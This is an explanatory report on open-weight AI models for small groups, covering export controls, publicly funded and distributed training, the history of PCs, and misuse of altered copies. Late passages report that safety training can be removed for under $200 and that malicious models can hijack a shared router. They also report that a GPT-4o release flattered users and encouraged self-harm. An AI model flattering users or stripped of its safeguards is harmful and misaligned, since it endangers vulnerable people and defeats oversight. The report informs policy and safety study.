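They are a tiny part of the total. Hugging Face passed two million models in 2025, many of them altered versions of other models. Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk studied about 348,000 models on the site in 2023 and found that over 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. Such counts miss models that groups keep to themselves, as Te Hiku does. A model with few downloads can also still be useful, since one made for a village's archives might need to be downloaded only once.

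The altered models come from a small number of base models, and more and more of these are Chinese. Researchers at Stanford University reported that 63% of the new altered models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Chinese models are also widely used on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and don't include people who run models at home, but a small group would probably consider these models first.

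### What if China restricts its weights?

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. One entry covers the core technology of large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that a model would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions:

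- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this by October 20, and the largest runs had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion weights. Four Chinese models had passed this mark, among them Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0.
- It is among the world's leaders, which the draft defines as a place in the global top ten for overall performance, a specialised ability, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

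The first two conditions hardly affect the models that small groups can run. Two trillion weights take up 1,000 GB even at 4 bits each. A model with 35 billion weights would need about 480 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁶ operations, many times what developers normally use. The third condition could affect them, because a cheap, popular small model might well reach a top ten by volume of use. The draft does not name a ranking, and rankings often disagree.

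The draft also has generous exemptions. Xie and Huang (2026) report the commerce ministry's explanation of them in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua. The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. A company that wanted to publish new weights would get an automatic licence, in most cases as soon as it applied. Companies could also keep selling access to hosted models without an export licence.

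Weights that a group has already downloaded are therefore safe, and the ministry says it wants open releases to continue. But a developer that can now publish a leading model whenever it likes would first have to apply for a licence. Although the licence would be automatic, officials could later make approval slower or less certain without a new law. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to release large models quickly, before the rules become final.

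One part of the announcement took effect at once and applies until the final list comes into force. It requires exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance, even if the transfer had already begun. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, notes that this includes licensing a model's weights for use abroad. It is less clear whether posting weights publicly also counts. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), posted on November 20, calls the range of activities that need registration "unsettled".

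The public consultation closed on November 15, and apparently no final list had appeared by early December. On November 17, JT&N still described the controls as a draft and warned companies not to treat the exemptions as law. Soon after the deadline, the state newspaper Global Times repeated the promise of automatic licences for open releases in a commentary, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on December 3, also treats the changes as a proposal, but its wording suggests that the firm wrote it before the consultation ended.

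Groups can also get models from other suppliers. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, and Mozilla reports that a major US lab returned to releasing open weights in the summer of 2026. Mistral in France publishes language models, and Black Forest Labs in Germany image models. These are companies too, and they can change their policies, as Stability AI did with its licence.

### A base model paid for by the public

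Switzerland's Apertus shows what replacing these suppliers requires. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released versions with 8 and 70 billion weights in September 2025. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. They published the training code and the means to reconstruct the data under terms that let anyone build on the result.

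With the formula used earlier for the advice charity, the larger model took roughly

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 29 million times as many operations as the charity's fine-tuning run used. The card that finished the charity's job in 36 minutes would need 2,000 years. If faster cards each sustained 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rented for $2.50 an hour, the run would take 5.8 million card-hours and cost about $15 million, not counting salaries, data preparation or failed attempts. This is a rough estimate, not the Swiss budget, but it is more than twice the money announced for the Mila–Mozilla project.

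In its developers' own tests, Apertus did about as well on general knowledge and reasoning as Llama 3.1, which Meta had released 14 months earlier. That could be good enough for a charity that wants help with letters. The charity would have a supplier that charges no licence fees and isn't trying to sell it a product, and it could find out what data the model was trained on. It would still depend on Swiss public funding for the next version. If that funding stopped, someone else could continue the work using the published code and data, but they would need a supercomputer.

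### Training over scattered machines

Volunteers could in principle pool their computers instead of asking a government for a large one. But in ordinary training, all the chips have to exchange results after every step, which takes special cables inside one building.

A method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes this comparison much rarer:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the weights.
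2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for about 100 steps.
3. The sites send each other the total change in their weights.
4. They average the changes, apply the result to the shared copy and start again.

In late 2024 Prime Intellect, a US company, used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. Its software shared results every 100 steps instead of every step and rounded the changes from four bytes per weight to one, which together cut the traffic by a factor of 400. The company trained the model on a trillion tokens at sites on three continents, using up to 14 servers at a time.

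The resulting model was about as good as Llama 2, which was by then over a year old. Training it took about 6 × 10²² operations, or 1% of the total for the larger Apertus. Companies or wealthy supporters supplied the servers, each of which had eight of Nvidia's best data-centre cards. Other projects have since attempted larger models. The method lets several universities or co-operatives at separate sites train a model together, but it does not reduce the amount of computing that somebody has to pay for.

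### Systems built from small contributed models

Groups could also combine the models they already have. For *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 236 researchers around the world for language models from their own work and received 61. They chose the 32 best, which averaged 5.3 billion weights, and tried 14 ways of making them work together.

The methods fall into three families. In the simplest, a router sends each question to whichever model seems most suitable. In the second, models read and improve one another's answers. The third combines the models' weights. Model Swarms, for example, treats each model's weights as a position in space. It repeatedly tests every model on practice questions and moves them all towards the best positions found so far.

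On 15 standard tests, the best combinations beat Llama 3.1 405B by about 17%, although that model has 2.4 times as many weights as all 32 contributed models put together. Performance rose by an average of 29% as the number of models grew from 2 to 32. Some of the gain came from variety rather than extra computing, since a system of eight different models did 14.5% better than one with eight copies of the same model. The combinations also solved over 15% of the problems that none of their member models had solved alone. When 30 paid raters compared answers without knowing their source, they preferred the combined system in 71% of cases and the contributor's own model in 11%.

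The comparison used models from 2024 because the contributed models date from about then. Current models are far stronger, so these results do not show that small contributions can match today's best. Some methods need more computing per question than Llama 3.1 405B, while the least demanding need no more than one small model.

The system was also only partly independent. Weights can be combined only if the models have the same architecture, so Feng and colleagues first trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the large Chinese company Alibaba, to imitate each contributed model. Model Swarms, one of the three most successful methods, therefore ran entirely on Alibaba's weights. The contributed models came from only a few families of base models. All the contributors were academics who agreed to include a model they had already released, and Feng and colleagues ran the system centrally.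 They acknowledge that they did not build any form of shared governance.

Open contribution exposes a shared pool to malicious models. When two of eight models in the pool were malicious, the router sent most questions to them and its accuracy fell by up to 73%. Methods that drew on all the models lost much less accuracy. Someone who submits many copies of one model can also get a router to send most questions to those copies.

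Three advice charities could still make good use of the idea if one had a model for debt, another for housing and a third for benefits. Feng and colleagues recommend routing for small pools of models like this one, where it is clear which model is the specialist. Each charity could keep changing its own model and withdraw it if the partnership failed.

### Can a community own weights that everyone can download?

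Te Hiku keeps control by hosting its models itself. At Sentient, the organisation behind the Dobby models, researchers Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath want communities to be able to publish their models' weights and still keep control. They call such models "loyal AI". A loyal model belongs to a community in three ways: outsiders need the community's approval to use the model and must share the income with the community, the model's values match those the members have agreed on, and the members decide what the model may do.

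The scheme relies on the deposits and secret question-and-answer pairs described earlier. The community needs thousands of these pairs because a host could record each question a tester asks and block it the next time.

Several parts of this remain unproven. Honest hosts have little reason to put down a deposit for a file that dishonest ones can download for free. A determined host could retrain the model, merge it with another or filter out strange questions, and any of these might hide the secret answers. The answers also identify a model but don't show whether its values have changed, so somebody would have to judge that separately, perhaps in a dispute over money. A small group that wants to keep outsiders from misusing its model would do better to keep it unpublished, as Te Hiku does.

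### What a downloaded copy secures, and how it ages

Price rises, closed accounts and China's draft rules do not affect a copy that a group has already downloaded, but the weights alone are not enough to run a model. The group should also save the tokenizer, the licence and a working version of the software that runs the model, because it may not be able to find them later. Adapters it has trained will keep working as long as it keeps the exact base model they were trained on.

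The file does not change, but a model learns nothing after its training ends, so a charity's model will not cover next year's housing law. Retrieval can supply the new text, though the model may still mix in the old rule from its training data. The model also falls further behind the best closed models. If models that run on one consumer card match the best closed models of about a year before, a group that keeps its copy for three years will have a model roughly four years behind. Whether that matters depends on the job. Hobbyists were still making adapters for Stable Diffusion XL two years after its release, because it produced the images they wanted.

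The software around a model also needs maintenance. New graphics cards and operating systems may not run old programs, and somebody has to fix security flaws in the programs that connect the model to the internet or to the group's files.

A group's own material can remain useful after the model trained on it is replaced. Mozilla has stopped developing DeepSpeech, the software Te Hiku used for its first speech model. The station still had its recordings, its transcripts and people who could hear when a transcript was wrong, so it could train a better model with Nvidia's software.

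## Does the move from mainframes to personal computers show where AI is going?

Nearly every small group that customises a model depends on the large organisation that trained it. The history of computers, often cited by people who expect this to change, is an imperfect guide to AI. Computers began as large shared machines and reached ordinary desks within about twenty years. Personal computers displaced shared ones for reasons that apply only partly to AI, and much of the work they took over has since gone back to shared machines.

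### From shared mainframes to the personal computer

In the early 1960s most computers were mainframes, large machines that only big organisations could afford. IBM had 69% to 80% of computer sales each year from 1961 to 1967, according to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*. Users usually handed in a job and came back later for the results. Time-sharing, which researchers at MIT demonstrated in November 1961, let many people share one machine by switching between their programs so fast that each user seemed to have it to themselves. Companies were soon selling time on such machines to customers who dialled in by telephone.

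Many experts expected computing to become a public utility, like electricity. Greenberger (1964), in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, imagined "information utilities" serving homes, shops and offices, and thought one or two giant firms would probably dominate the industry if it stayed in private hands. Douglas Parkhill, a Canadian technologist, developed the idea in his 1966 book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. History of Information credits him with foreseeing much of today's cloud computing, including its seemingly infinite supply of computing. *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016) reprints a forecast by the management writer that in twenty years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as a steam-powered generating plant.

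Meanwhile, computers were getting smaller. Between 1968 and 1972, 91 new companies introduced minicomputers, and a complete one typically cost about $20,000, according to *The Shaping of the Personal Computer* (Campbell-Kelly, Aspray and colleagues, 2013). In November 1971 Intel began selling the microprocessor, which put a computer's central processor on a single chip. It cost about $1,000 at first, but competition soon cut the price of microprocessors to about $100.

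The Altair 8800, announced in January 1975, was the first microprocessor-based computer that an ordinary person could afford. It came as a $397 kit with 256 bytes of memory and no keyboard or screen, so owners entered programs by flicking switches. Two years later the Apple II offered a keyboard and a plastic case. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released for the Apple II in December 1979, let a manager change one figure and see the effect almost instantly, whereas a shared computer took several seconds. Campbell-Kelly and colleagues think popular histories exaggerate VisiCalc's role. Apple estimated that the program accounted for only 25,000 of the 130,000 computers the company sold before September 1980. In August 1981 IBM launched its own personal computer (PC), which became the standard that other manufacturers copied.

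Hardly anyone predicted the move to personal computers. In 1974 even the activists who wanted to free computing from large institutions pictured a cheap terminal connected to a central utility. Ken Olsen, head of the minicomputer maker DEC, turned down a proposal for a personal machine that year. *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026) quotes his view at the time: "The world is going time-sharing." DEC later spent $900 million on three competing lines of personal computers and got almost nothing back.

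Time-sharing collapsed around 1983 and 1984. According to a 2009 column in Communications of the ACM, regular users were paying perhaps $300 a month. A fully equipped IBM PC had cost $2,880 at its launch, so a buyer could recover the price in under ten months. The PC also needed no telephone connection and very little maintenance.

Later these advantages disappeared. Communication became almost free, while security problems and constant software updates made it more expensive for people to maintain their own machines. Companies such as Salesforce, founded in 1999, began to rent out software that ran in their data centres, and Google put a word processor and a spreadsheet on the web. By the 2010s, cloud computing resembled what Parkhill and Drucker had predicted, although they had been wrong about the 1980s.

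### Grosch's law and how microprocessors ended it

The forecasters of the 1960s had an economic reason to expect sharing. In 1953 Herb Grosch, a computer scientist, proposed a rule that people now usually state as

computing power = k × price²

where k is a constant for machines of the same period. Suppose a computer that costs $1 million does one unit of work an hour. A $2 million computer then does four units, while two $1 million computers do two units between them. The single large machine does twice the work for the same money, so two companies would do better to share it than to buy one small machine each.

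The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes Grosch's original rule that a calculation becomes ten times as cheap if the machine does it a hundred times as fast. In his example, a multiplication cost about four cents when a person did it with a desk calculator, while a large computer did a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. The computer was therefore 100 times as cheap, so by Grosch's rule it should have been 10,000 times as fast. This is correct if the person did 100 multiplications an hour.

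The evidence for Grosch's law was never very strong. Kenneth Knight studied computers built between 1944 and 1967, and his combined data for several years came close to fitting it. The Shape of Code points out that individual years do not fit nearly as well. In *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985), Phillip Ein-Dor found that the law seemed to hold among machines of similar size but not between classes such as minicomputers and mainframes. Two years later, in *Economies of scale in computing*, Haim Mendelson concluded that doubling the money spent only doubled the computing power. If so, a company had no reason to share a large machine just to get more computing for its money.

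Microprocessors brought about this shift because a chip is expensive to design but cheap to copy. A mainframe maker had to recover its costs from a limited number of customers, while Intel could sell the same design to many computer makers and hobbyists. The savings from scale now came from making many identical chips, so even someone buying a single small computer benefited.

Grosch disagreed, arguing in Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited* that a cheap desktop computer stops being cheap once its owner adds disks, memory, printers and software. Extras did raise the price of an IBM PC, from about $1,600 for the most basic version to over $2,500 for one with a disk drive and enough memory to be useful, but that was still far less than the price of a minicomputer. His objection applies better to AI than to PCs, since upkeep would be the advice charity's largest cost in running its own model.

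### The argument that AI will follow the same path

Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, compares today's AI with the mainframe era. The argument has three premises:

1. Hardware that can run AI models is getting cheaper and is now built into ordinary phones and laptops.
2. Small models are improving, and retrieval lets them use information stored on the device.
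3. People and organisations want more privacy and control than a central service gives them.

Ahn concludes that much of the AI people use every day will run on their own devices. He expects large companies, rather than individuals with laptops, to keep training foundation models. Individuals and organisations would then customise those models with adapters, fine-tuning and their own documents.

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, made a similar comparison in his June 2025 talk *Software is Changing (Again)*. He said that language models are at roughly the stage computers had reached in the 1960s. They are expensive to run, so companies keep them in data centres, and customers share them over a network because nobody needs a whole one to themselves. He thinks the personal computing revolution in AI hasn't happened yet. In his notes on the talk, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces,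 he writes that developers distribute models like utilities "for now".

According to gu-log's *Karpathy's Viral Speech Decoded* (2026), Karpathy saw an early sign of change in Apple's Mac Mini, a small desktop computer that runs some models surprisingly well. It can do this because a computer answering one person spends most of its time reading weights from memory, not doing arithmetic. To produce each token, it must read every weight that the model uses for that token. If the model uses three billion weights per token at 4 bits each, the computer must read 1.5 GB per token, so one that reads 150 GB a second can produce at most 100 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, and it does not require a data-centre card.

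### Does cheaper hardware favour personal machines?

Time-sharing ended because buying a small computer became cheap compared with paying for time on a shared one. Hosted models are so cheap that most small groups have no such incentive to buy a machine, and cheaper chips reduce data centres' costs too.

| | Time-sharing and the PC, early 1980s | Hosted and local models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill for the shared service | About $300 a month for a regular user | About $150 a year for the invented advice charity |
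| Price of a machine | $2,880 for a fully equipped IBM PC | Perhaps $3,000 for a desktop with plenty of memory |
| Time to recover the price | Under ten months | About twenty years, ignoring upkeep |
| Connection | Telephone charges | Almost free |
| Speed | The PC usually responded faster | The hosted model usually responds faster |

There is an older rule for deciding when to own a machine. In 1932 IBM opened the first of several bureaus that processed data for customers on punched-card machines. The column in Communications of the ACM explains that the bureaus were cheaper for customers with little work, while those with a lot of work saved money by having their own equipment. The same calculation works for a model:

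questions needed per year = yearly cost of the machine / saving per question

If the charity's $3,000 desktop lasts four years and takes $3,000 of staff time a year to maintain, it costs $3,750 a year. Google's Pro model costs 1.2 cents per question without reasoning, and electricity for the desktop costs about 0.14 cents, so each question answered locally saves about 1.06 cents. To break even, the charity would need to ask about 350,000 questions a year, 28 times as many as it asks now. A busy office with several programmers might reach that number, particularly if they use models that work through long tasks.

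Shared machines also waste less capacity. Nicholas Carr's *The End of Corporate Computing*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites an IBM estimate that desktop computers used only about 5% of their capacity. At that rate, each hour of useful work costs 20 times as much as it would if the machine were always busy. PCs still replaced time-sharing because they were cheap enough to leave idle. Low use is therefore not a decisive argument against personal AI.

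But sharing saves more with language models than it did with mainframes. A server can read a weight from memory once and use it to answer dozens of customers at the same time, while a Mac Mini with one user has to read it for that user alone. This explains the energy saving that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured on data-centre cards. Even if memory becomes much cheaper, a busy server will keep this advantage over a computer with one user.

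### Training still rewards scale

Training a better model takes much more computing. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that ten times as much computing lowered a language model's loss by only about 11%. Training therefore has diminishing returns to size, unlike the computers described by Grosch's law, which gave a buyer four times the computing power for twice the money. Large developers can still afford to train better models because they spread the cost over many customers. A model that costs $500 million to train costs $5 per person if 100 million people use it. A village of 500 people that trained the same model for itself would pay $1 million per person.

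A village does not have to train the model if someone publishes the weights. Open weights resemble the microprocessor in that both are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. But unlike Intel, which earned money on each chip, a developer earns nothing when somebody downloads its weights. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, supports local models but worries that companies will become less willing to give them away as training costs rise. He would like governments to pay for more of them.

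A PC owner could also create something new. According to Campbell-Kelly and colleagues, starting a software business took only a computer and the skills of a talented first-year student, and thousands of firms were started this way. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc in their spare time.

PC owners depended on other companies for their processors, but a processor runs whatever program it receives. A tenants' association that wrote a program in 1982 to track repairs could decide exactly what the program did. If the association fine-tunes a model today, it changes some of the model's behaviour but keeps many of the original developer's choices, including some it may not know about.

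Power over the industry also did not spread as widely as PCs did. Microsoft received between $10 and $50 for nearly every IBM PC or compatible machine sold, because they came with its operating system. Personal AI could similarly run on millions of separate computers while nearly everyone used a base model from one of a few developers.

### How good does a personal model need to be?

Supporters of personal AI reply that it doesn't have to match the best hosted models. The first PCs were much weaker than mainframes, and VisiCalc took up only about 25,000 bytes of memory, but a manager planning a budget needed no more than that. Raffel expects models that fit on a personal computer to become good enough for most work. He gives the example of Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which runs at a useful speed on a recent MacBook Pro and scores about the same on one index as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a capable closed model.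 (The essay bears the date June 2025 but cites pages from April 2026.)

This is a strong reply for tasks that do not change much. If a model can summarise the minutes of a village meeting accurately today, it will still be able to do so next year, however much the best hosted models improve. The village would gain little from a better model and might prefer to keep the minutes on its own computer.

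What people consider good enough can change, though. By 1983 many businesses wanted Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet program that could also draw charts and hold far more data than VisiCalc. It ran only on the IBM PC, and its sales reached $53 million that year, while Apple lost ground in offices. The better product still ran on a personal machine, whereas new abilities in AI usually appear first in models that are too large to run on one.

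When two sides compete, whether a model is good enough also depends on what the other side is using. A tenants' association might be happy with a local model that writes clear letters, until the landlord's lawyers start using a much better model to find weaknesses in them. The same problem arises in cyber security, where a defender's model has to keep up with the attackers'. Being even a few months behind can matter a great deal in these cases.

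### Do people want control enough to look after a machine?

PC buyers wanted control. Campbell-Kelly and colleagues describe the freedom people felt when they had their own machine and no longer had to accept the "take-it-or-leave-it services" of a computer centre. A manager could also adapt a spreadsheet to a problem that the computer centre had no time for.

The later move to cloud computing shows that many people will give up control to avoid work. Communications of the ACM's *Cloud Computing* points out that people who run programs on their own computers must install, configure and update them, and that each update can cause problems with other programs. With a web service, the provider does nearly all of this. Local models bring back these chores. Raffel notes that a user must choose a model that fits the machine, decide how far to compress it and find software that can run it, whereas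 a hosted model needs only a chat window.

Better tools would reduce the work, and Mozilla and Mila are trying to provide them. Device makers could also preinstall a model on phones and laptops, so that owners would not need to do anything. That might put AI on many more personal devices, but the manufacturer would choose the model and its updates. Owners would get some privacy, but not necessarily the power to set the model's standards.

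The history supports a mixture of personal and shared AI more than a complete move in either direction. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz observes in *Death of Software. Nah* that the number of PCs in use grew from under 100 million to nearly a billion in the run-up to the internet, and that data centres grew at the same time. PC hardware later replaced much of the mainframe equipment in those data centres. With AI, people might plausibly use local models for private or routine work and hosted ones for difficult questions.

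### How PCs got past the computing department

In 1980, a manager could buy an Apple II and VisiCalc for $3,000 out of a departmental budget, or even a personal one. A mainframe cost so much that senior management had to approve the purchase, and specialists decided who could use it and which programs it ran. The PC let employees bypass those specialists and often do useful work sooner, but nobody had to check their programs, back up their files or make sure that two departments were using the same figures.

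People also copied software from one another on floppy disks, and viruses spread the same way. The Brain virus, which two brothers in Pakistan wrote in 1986, is generally considered the first for the IBM PC. It hid in the part of a disk that the computer read at startup, then copied itself to other disks. Companies gradually responded with antivirus programs and networks that let a central department decide what employees could install. By the 2000s many office workers could no longer install programs on their work PCs themselves.

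A local model can get into an organisation just as easily. An adviser at the charity could download one in an evening and use it to answer clients without telling anyone. The charity might notice a hosted chatbot in its network records or on a bill, but a model running on a laptop would appear in neither. The charity would then have no record of which model had written an answer, and no way to test the model in advance.

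Open-weight models are also harder to repair. When a provider finds a fault in a hosted model, it can change the model for all its customers at once. The upstream developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but everyone with an old copy has to hear about it and decide to replace it. A company in the 1990s could collect its employees' PCs and inspect them. An upstream developer can't do the same with downloaded copies of its weights, and often doesn't know who has them.

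The parallel is limited because the Brain virus copied itself, whereas a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it. Organisations also have decades of experience with unapproved software, and an advice charity could start with a list of the models it has tested. A ban on all local models might work less well, because employees often secretly keep using tools they find useful.

### Private generators and the electricity grid

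Electricity generation moved in the opposite direction from the PC, from private plants to central utilities. In 1902 the United States had 50,000 private generating plants, most built by companies for their own use, and 3,600 utility power stations. Factories still produced about 60% of the country's electricity in 1907. Utilities' share rose to 70% in 1920 and 80% in 1930, according to Carr's article.

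Larger turbines made power cheaper, and alternating current could carry it over long distances. Utilities could also keep their expensive generators busy because their customers needed electricity at different times of day. Samuel Insull, who ran a power company in Chicago, realised he could therefore charge factories less than it cost them to run their own generators. Carr predicted in 2005 that companies would give up their own data centres for the same reason. In 2015 he wrote on his blog, Rough Type, that he had got plenty of details wrong but had been right about the rise of the cloud.

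If AI follows electricity, most groups will buy answers from large providers and own very little. The comparison fits the costs well, because data centres save money by serving many customers at once, but it fits the product badly. Electricity from one power station is as good as electricity from another, and supplying it doesn't reveal what a customer is reading. Two models can give a tenant different advice, and a provider may receive the tenant's name and rent arrears along with the question. Greenberger noticed part of this difference in 1964, when he wrote that a utility delivers electricity without guidance from the consumer, while a computer's user directs its work. Groups that want their own standards therefore have a reason to own a model, whereas factory owners had no such reason to own a generator.

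### Free software

The free-software movement is a more hopeful comparison. Hobbyists freely copied programs in the 1970s, and Bill Gates made himself unpopular at a conference for Altair owners by attacking the practice. Companies then increasingly sold software without the source code customers needed to change it. In 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman announced GNU, a free operating system that anyone could study, alter and share. In 1991 Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux, which became the central part that GNU lacked. Linux now runs most of the world's web servers, and Android phones are based on it.

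Karpathy suggests that Meta's Llama models could play the role of Linux, with closed models in the role of Windows. If so, people around the world would work on shared models, and companies would rely on them instead of building their own. Small groups could then use a first-rate base model without having to trust one supplier.

However, it is harder for people to work together on improving a model than on improving software. A programmer in Brazil can find a fault in Linux, correct ten lines and send them to the maintainers, who can include the correction in the next version for everyone. A village that fine-tunes Llama on its archives changes weights that nobody can read as they would read a program, and its changes rarely end up in the next Llama. Volunteers also rarely have the hardware to train a leading model.

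Free software also gave individuals less control than its supporters hoped. Linux succeeded mainly on servers, many of which belong to companies that rent out closed services. The article on cloud computing in Communications of the ACM observed that volunteers could write a word processor to compete with Microsoft's, but it was less clear how they would run a web service to compete with Google's. The same could happen with open models if hosting companies use them more than small groups do.

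### Encryption

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the source code as a book, because the rules treated printed text more leniently than software. People in other countries could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

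The controls also weakened the products companies were allowed to sell. Web browsers for export typically used 40-bit secret keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on ordinary computers. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but some software continued to support the weakened methods. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using them.

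Opponents of controls on open weights expect similar results, with determined people getting the files anyway while law-abiding groups would have to use worse models. The comparison is strong for weights a developer has already published, because people can copy them as easily as PGP.

The comparison with encryption is much weaker for models that nobody has trained yet. A skilled programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, on any computer. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can count and control, and the developer can decide not to release the weights. Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it, whereas a model can help its user protect a client's records or attack someone else's. Governments gave up most of their controls on encryption partly because online shopping and banking depended on it. They would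 have less reason to give up controls on a model if its main effect were to make attacks easier.

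## What harm can deliberately altered copies do?

Anyone who can retrain an open-weight model can also train away its safeguards. The best-documented harm so far comes from altered image models, which people use to make sexual pictures of real people, including children. Many experts also fear cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they disagree about how much open weights add to those dangers.

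### Safeguards that users can remove

A downloaded model lacks the provider's filters, and it can also lose the refusals that its developer trained into the weights. This sometimes happens by accident when a group fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose. Removing the refusals deliberately is cheap. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by a US government agency, cites researchers who spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, without making the model worse at other things. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them more laborious.

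Most people who want such a model can download one. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Casper (2025) said that a search of Hugging Face for two common labels found about 7,000 language models that people had altered to have no safeguards. A keyword search counts every copy of the same model and misses any with other names. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) used a wider search and had an AI model sort the results. It identified 3,471 original models without safeguards published between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly made by other people. The most common size was 3 to 8 billion weights, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop.

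These numbers measure supply, not harm. A novelist may want a model that will write a murderer's dialogue, and a security tester may need one that will discuss malware. 10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended such models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, for purposes such as fraud or hacking, and judged that the rest could be used for good or ill. The programs averaged about seven "stars", GitHub's version of a bookmark, so most probably have few users.

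### No monitoring, no recall, no limit on copies

Providers of closed models also fail to stop some misuse, but they can respond when they find it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company said it had banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on a system it oversees. When a model runs on a private computer, its developer receives no record of what the user asks.

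Developers also cannot recall a faulty model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. After outside testers identified the problem, OpenAI switched everyone back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

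A developer also cannot limit the number of copies. The original models that 10a Labs found had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, on other accounts and sometimes on other sites. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain. One account that held 11% of the repackaged copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but people who downloaded its models can keep using them or upload them again.

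The same three features protect an advice charity's privacy and independence, so a rule that denied them to criminals would also deny them to the charity.

### Sexual images of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied publicly shared models that people had altered to produce deepfake pictures of identifiable individuals. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 each. Four-fifths were tagged as LoRAs, the same kind of adapter that hobbyists train for cartoon characters.

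Some of the people depicted were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image models, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were deepfake models, and 96% of these depicted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the subject's consent.

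Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai depicted real people. A small group of users uploaded a large share of the models. One person had uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

It is harder to tell how many sexual images people made with these models. Hawkins and colleagues worked from the models' names, tags and descriptions, and for ethical reasons generated no pictures. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those words. Download counts are ambiguous too, since a person might never use a model they download, or might make thousands of pictures with it. The study also leaves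 out privately shared models.

After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, about 5,000 deepfake models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to a report cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). That is about one-seventh of the 33,804 adapters of real people that the paper had separately counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made these models harder for a casual user to find.

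### Images of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it taken down. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Where they recorded the child's sex, 97% of the AI images showed girls.

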